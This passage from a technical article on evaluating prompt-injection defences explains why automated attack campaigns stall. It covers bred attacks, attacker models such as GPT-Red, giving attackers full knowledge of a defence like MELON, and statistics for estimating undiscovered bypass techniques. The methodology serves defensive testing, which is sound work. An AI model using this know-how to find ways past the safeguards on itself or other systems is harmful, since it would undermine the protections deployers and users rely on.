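The third premise is false for the per-round rate. In the model of breeding described earlier, the rate reaches 41% in the second round and stays there, because it depends on how often attacks bred from earlier bypasses succeed. If the attacker then discovers a second technique that works just as often, the rate doesn't change, although the developer now has two weaknesses to repair. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an attack program for prompt injection, therefore measures the success rate and the number of distinct working techniques separately. According to the paper, most automated attack programs don't optimise for the number of techniques.

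Coverage does rise with every newly broken goal, but a coverage curve can also go flat while many weaknesses remain.

### Six rival explanations

| Explanation | Premise that fails | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost variety | The attacker kept adapting | Several new campaigns in parallel, from fresh seeds | They find techniques or goals that the old campaign missed |
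| Weak mutator | An adapting attacker finds what remains | Another attacker model, with everything else unchanged | The new model breaks more goals |
| Judge can't register further success | New weaknesses raise the rate | People rescore a random sample of successes and failures | They find bypasses that the judge missed, or many false ones |
| Only hard goals left | An adapting attacker finds what remains | More queries, information about the defence, or human attackers for the unbroken goals | The goals fall slowly, or only to people or informed attackers |
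| Spent budget | The attacker kept adapting | More queries for the same campaign | Coverage rises again |
| Too few bypasses to breed from | The attacker kept adapting | Working attacks from elsewhere as seeds | The rate climbs once the mutator has parents |

Most of these tests use extra queries, which could make the curve rise again by themselves, so the tester also has to continue the old campaign, unchanged, for the same number of queries. Suppose five new campaigns of 800 queries each break a total of six more goals. If 4,000 more queries in the old campaign break only one more, the old campaign had probably lost its variety. If they also break six, it had stopped too early.

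Loss of variety and a shortage of bypasses to breed from are easy to tell apart without a test. A campaign that has lost its variety can still have a high bypass rate, though it uses few techniques. The rate is low when there are too few bypasses to breed from, as it was when Ge and colleagues stopped MART.

### Restarting a campaign or continuing it

Nasr and colleagues' search program usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so running out of queries can't explain most of its plateaus. They suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in further rounds of the same search, but didn't test this.

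In an experiment at OpenAI, reported in *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a GPT-5-series model. The attacker broke more test cases when it could see the results of its earlier attempts and revise them than when every attempt was independent, especially when the number of queries was large.

The two findings are compatible because an attacker can run several campaigns, each long enough to learn from its own results. Starting over after every query would prevent that learning, and never starting over can leave the attacker stuck on an early idea.

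In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They later trained one attacker against nine models. Its attacks on one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. A tester whose campaign has stalled could therefore breed attacks against several other models for a while and use the results as seeds.

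### A better attacker model

To find out whether the mutator is too weak, a tester has to replace it and keep the target, goals and judge the same. Wallace and colleagues did this on ten tasks in which the attacker had to extract private data from a coding agent. They compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red, an attacker they made by training GPT-5.5 further. Both used the same software, which let them carry lessons from one task to the next and choose which task to attack, and each had three runs.

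GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to break them. A tester with only GPT-5.5 would have seen a plateau and could have concluded that the remaining tasks were secure.

Ten tasks are a small sample, and OpenAI was testing its own attacker on its own agent. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-Red had already practised against OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. Part of GPT-Red's advantage may therefore have come from practice on similar models, which an outside attacker might not have.

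If a stronger attacker's bypass rate levels off at the same point as a weaker one's, a weak mutator is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because two language models with similar training may both fail to produce the same attacks.

### When the judge sets the level

A judge's errors put a floor and a ceiling on the reported bypass rate. If the judge recognises 90% of real bypasses and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as bypasses, the reported rate will average between 30% and 90%, whatever the attacker does. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, gives these as rough figures for judges that look for set phrases, such as an agreeable opening. With such a judge, the reported rate could level off at 90% because every attack succeeds, or at 30% because none does.

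Between these extremes, the scorer can hide most of a change in the bypass rate. If 5% of attacks really succeed, it will report 33%, and about six of every seven reported bypasses will be false. *Agentic Security* describes a real case in which a test program reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

People should rescore a sample of the failures as well as the successes, because an automatic judge that misses a new kind of bypass also keeps the curve flat. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the automatic check sometimes failed, and participants could appeal to human judges. Automated attacks have no participants to appeal, so testers need to sample the failures themselves. If people read 300 randomly chosen failures and find no real bypass, the 95% upper bound on the share of failures that were misjudged is about 1%.

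Rescoring can also lower a bypass rate. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human attacks on GPT-5.6, the judge recorded one success, which they found on inspection to be a grading error.

### Hard goals and missing information

A hard goal can look impossible in a short campaign. If each query has a 1 in 5,000 chance of achieving the goal, 800 queries will achieve it about 15% of the time, and 10,000 queries about 86% of the time.

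Some goals are impossible only because of how the test works. In a few scenarios, the attacker had to get the assistant to pass on a secret that the Protect AI filter mistook for an attack and removed. No attack could have succeeded, so Nasr and colleagues left these scenarios out of the results for that filter. If they had kept them, coverage would have levelled off below 100% for any attacker.

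For the remaining goals, a tester can find out whether the attacker lacks ability or only information. The clearest example is Nasr and colleagues' test of MELON, in which a full description of the defence raised the search program's coverage from 76% to 95%, or from about 61 to 76 of the 80 scenarios. The mutator and the target were the same, so the first search had missed weaknesses in about 15 scenarios that the same program could exploit.

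Runs of the program vary, but a difference this large is unlikely to be sampling error. Without the description, the program had relied on chance to find attacks that got past MELON. A real attacker could get the same information from the published paper and code, so the 95% bypass rate is the better estimate of how well MELON protects an assistant.

Even without the whole design, detailed feedback on rejected attacks may raise the plateau, as in Zhou's experiments with add-ons for AI agents.

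### People compared with programs

Human attackers are a useful test because they may try things that no mutator would suggest. Nasr and colleagues compared the search program with contest participants on 29 scenarios. The program broke 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries each, while the participants together broke all 29. The program had therefore missed an existing weakness in nine scenarios.

The program had only one run per scenario and the participants had many, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better attackers than programs. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, three runs per scenario would on average leave fewer than one of the 29 scenarios unbroken. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but restarts might have closed much of the gap between the program and the participants.

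Nasr and colleagues also report that people needed fewer queries than the program, as few as 50 for the best participant. But they counted a scenario as broken at a given budget if any participant broke it within that many queries. If 300 people send 50 attacks each, the defence faces 15,000 attacks, compared with the program's 800.

Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The program beat two of them, and the third broke only about two more scenarios than the program did. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, and many were inexperienced or sent the same text repeatedly.

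The contest's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. On one task, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% worked with the PromptGuard filter in place. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Participants may instead have reused prompts they had perfected on the undefended version, or different people may have attempted the two challenges.

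Some of the published rates are 0.0%, including those for GPT-5 on one task with and without a filter, although Nasr and colleagues say that participants beat every challenge. A few successes among thousands of submissions would round to zero. The scoring rule may also have lowered the rates, because the contest counted an attack only if the assistant also completed the user's task. The main comparison with the program ignored that task.

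Stronger attacker models have since matched or beaten human attackers in one comparison. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 had about the same average success rate as the human attackers when it could not test its attacks first, and a higher rate when it could. GPT-Red's success rate was higher still.

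This result compares averages, so it doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues' result. A program can beat the average human attack and still miss a weakness that one person in 400 would find. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. The human attacks were also a fixed set, whereas GPT-Red could revise its attacks against the target and had trained on OpenAI's earlier models.

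To diagnose a plateau, it is more useful to know which goals people and the program each break than which of them breaks more overall. A tester can give people only the goals that the program has failed to break, tell them how the defence works, and set a fixed number of attempts. If they break several of these goals, the plateau reflected the limits of the program. If they break none, the result is informative only if they tried hard, so the tester should record how many people took part and how many attacks they sent.

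### Estimating what the campaign has missed

Software testers have the same problem when a fuzzer stops finding bugs. Böhme (*STADS*, 2018) borrowed a solution from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will see the common species many times and miss many of the rare ones. The number of species caught only once helps estimate how many are still missing. Böhme treats each test input as one captured insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

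The same calculation works for bypasses if the tester sorts them by technique. Let n be the number of bypasses and f₁ the number of techniques that appear in exactly one of them. The Good–Turing rule, which goes back to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next bypass will use a technique not yet seen as

f₁ / n

If a campaign has produced 400 bypasses and six techniques appear only once, the estimate is 6/400, or 1.5%.

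To see why the rule works, a tester can remove each of the 400 bypasses in turn and check whether its technique appears among the other 399. The technique will be missing only for the six, which are 1.5% of the collection. The next bypass is in much the same position as a removed one, provided that it comes from the same process as the others, so the chance that its technique is new is also about 1.5%.

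The 1.5% is the chance that the next bypass uses a new technique. If the campaign took 1,000 attacks to produce its 400 bypasses, the chance that the next attack succeeds with a new technique is 6/1,000, or 0.6%.

A probability of 1.5% could belong to one missing technique or be spread across a thousand very rare ones, so the estimate doesn't give the number of missing techniques. Ecologists often estimate the minimum number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. With six techniques seen once and three seen twice, the estimated minimum is six missing techniques.

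The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the techniques. If every rewording counts as a technique, nearly every technique appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%. If the tester uses only three broad categories, the estimate will probably be zero. The tester should therefore fix the categories before the campaign starts.

Even with independent samples, the estimate is imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error can be as large as about 0.61/n. For 400 bypasses, this corresponds to a typical error of about four percentage points, which is larger than the estimate of 1.5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a weaker guarantee, that with 95% confidence the true probability lies within about 26 percentage points of the estimate when n is 400. Both figures are for the worst case, so the error will often be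 smaller, but a tester can't treat 1.5% as an upper limit.

A related method covers campaigns with no bypasses. A fuzzer records which parts of a program each input reaches, even if nothing crashes. A first crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the chance of seeing any new behaviour. Böhme calls the chance of finding a vulnerability after an unsuccessful campaign the residual risk. For a language model, the tester could sort replies into types, such as different kinds of refusal and partial answer. If 20 types have each appeared exactly once in 5,000 replies, the estimated chance that the next attack produces a new type is 0.4%. This is also the estimated upper limit on the chance of a first bypass.

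### Why breeding makes the estimate too low

The Good–Turing rule assumes that every bypass is an independent draw from a process that doesn't change. Breeding violates both conditions.

Suppose that only 40 of the 400 bypasses came from fresh attacks, and the other 360 are children that use the same techniques as their parents. Among the 40 fresh bypasses, 12 techniques appeared once, so the rule gives a 30% chance that the next fresh bypass will use a new technique. But successful children then reused six of those 12 techniques, so those six now appear at least twice. That leaves only six techniques that appear once in the whole collection, and the rule gives 6/400, or 1.5%.

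| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate from all 400 bypasses | 1.5% |
| Chance that the next bypass in this campaign is new | 3% |
| Chance that the next fresh bypass is new | 30% |

The second figure is 3% because one bypass in ten is fresh and 30% of fresh bypasses use a new technique. The estimate from all the bypasses is half that, 1.5%, because breeding has copied half of the 12 techniques that would otherwise have appeared once. If the mutator had successfully copied all 12, the estimate would have been zero, however many techniques the campaign had missed. For someone who starts a new campaign with fresh attacks, the relevant figure is 30%, so the 1.5% estimate is too low by a factor of 20.

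*Just Wing It* (2024) proves a similar result for sequences in which neighbouring samples tend to be the same. If the set of possible samples is very large, the Good–Turing estimate can stay too low however many samples the tester collects. A bred campaign repeats itself in a similar way because new attacks are bred from earlier successes, though it isn't exactly this kind of sequence.

The second violation is that the attacker changes. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the probability of finding a particular error rises during a campaign, because the fuzzer builds on inputs that have brought it closer to that error. An estimate based on the whole campaign therefore partly describes an earlier, weaker attacker.

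Some evidence suggests that the problem is manageable for ordinary software. Böhme ran AFL, a fuzzer that breeds its inputs, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more data. However, AFL changes files at random, so a new file can easily trigger behaviour that its parent did not. A language model instructed to preserve a successful trick will produce more copies, so the bias may be larger.

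The rule can also overestimate the chance of a discovery. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that it often did so for fuzzers that don't learn from earlier results, because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once and the rule counts each piece separately. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input had reached, and divide by the total number of inputs. The median error of their estimate was about a fifth of the rule's.

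For fuzzers that do breed, one correction makes a separate estimate for each parent and weights it by the chance that the program will choose that parent next. A parent with no children yet counts as 100%, and one with n children but no behaviour seen only once counts as 1/(n + 2). Suppose that an archive has two parents. The program chooses the first 90% of the time, and none of its 198 successful children uses a technique that appears only once. It chooses the second 10% of the time, and two of its eight successful children use such techniques. The corrected estimate is

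0.9 × 1/200 + 0.1 × 2/8 = 3.0%

compared with 2/206, or 1.0%, without the correction. The neglected parent supplies most of the estimate.

Testers of language models have two simpler options. They can reserve part of every round for fresh attacks, generate these the same way each time, and apply the Good–Turing rule only to the bypasses from those attacks. Or they can run several independent campaigns and treat each as a single sample, which lets them breed attacks within a campaign. Lee and Böhme's method then estimates the chance that another campaign will find something new. If four of ten campaigns each found at least one technique that none of the others did, the estimate is 40%, even if all ten curves are flat.

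### When to stop

A campaign meant only to show that attackers can break a defence can stop at the first human-confirmed bypass. A developer who wants to assess the remaining weaknesses needs a different stopping rule. A bypass rate that stays flat for 20 rounds is not enough, because all 20 rounds may consist of copies of the same attack.

A better rule uses whole campaigns. Suppose the developer will accept a 10% chance that another campaign finds something new. If the true chance were 10% or more, the probability that 29 independent campaigns in a row would find nothing new is at most

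0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

If 29 independent campaigns all end without a discovery, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a campaign making one is below 10%. The campaigns are independent only if they start from separately drawn seeds and don't share an archive.

If one of the 29 campaigns finds a bypass, the developer adds it to the list of known bypasses and starts a new series. But a developer who tries often enough will eventually get a clean series by luck, so the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion can be divided among the attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that. The first series then needs 36 clean campaigns and the second needs 42. At 800 queries per campaign, the first series takes 28,800 queries, about a ninth of what GCG uses to tune a single string. If the 800 queries are for one goal, as in Nasr and colleagues' tests, each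 goal needs its own 28,800.

The developer should test the rival explanations before starting the count. Thirty-six campaigns with the same weak mutator will probably stall at the same place, and a judge that misses a kind of bypass will miss it every time. The attacker should therefore be the strongest model available and have a full description of the defence. People should rescore a sample of the failures and try the unbroken goals themselves. If any of these steps produces new bypasses, the developer should improve the attacker or the judge before counting.

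*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits such guarantees to attackers with similar or fewer resources and no more efficient tools, and recommends that a security certificate state the conditions under which it holds. Zhou's measure of risk for agent add-ons has the same limits built in. Zhou defines it as the probability that an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of rounds and tool calls, given a particular set of seeds, target model and security check. A claim that follows these examples might read:

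> We ran 36 independent campaigns of 800 queries each against version 3 of the defence. The attacker was model A, with seeds from set S and a full description of the defence. None found a technique that was not already on our list. With 95% confidence, another campaign of this kind has less than a 10% chance of finding a new one.

This wording does not imply that few weaknesses remain or that a better attacker would also fail. A list of known bypasses should accompany the claim, because a defence can pass this test while old attacks still work on it. If the developer fixes those weaknesses, the result does not apply to the new version, and the count has to start again.
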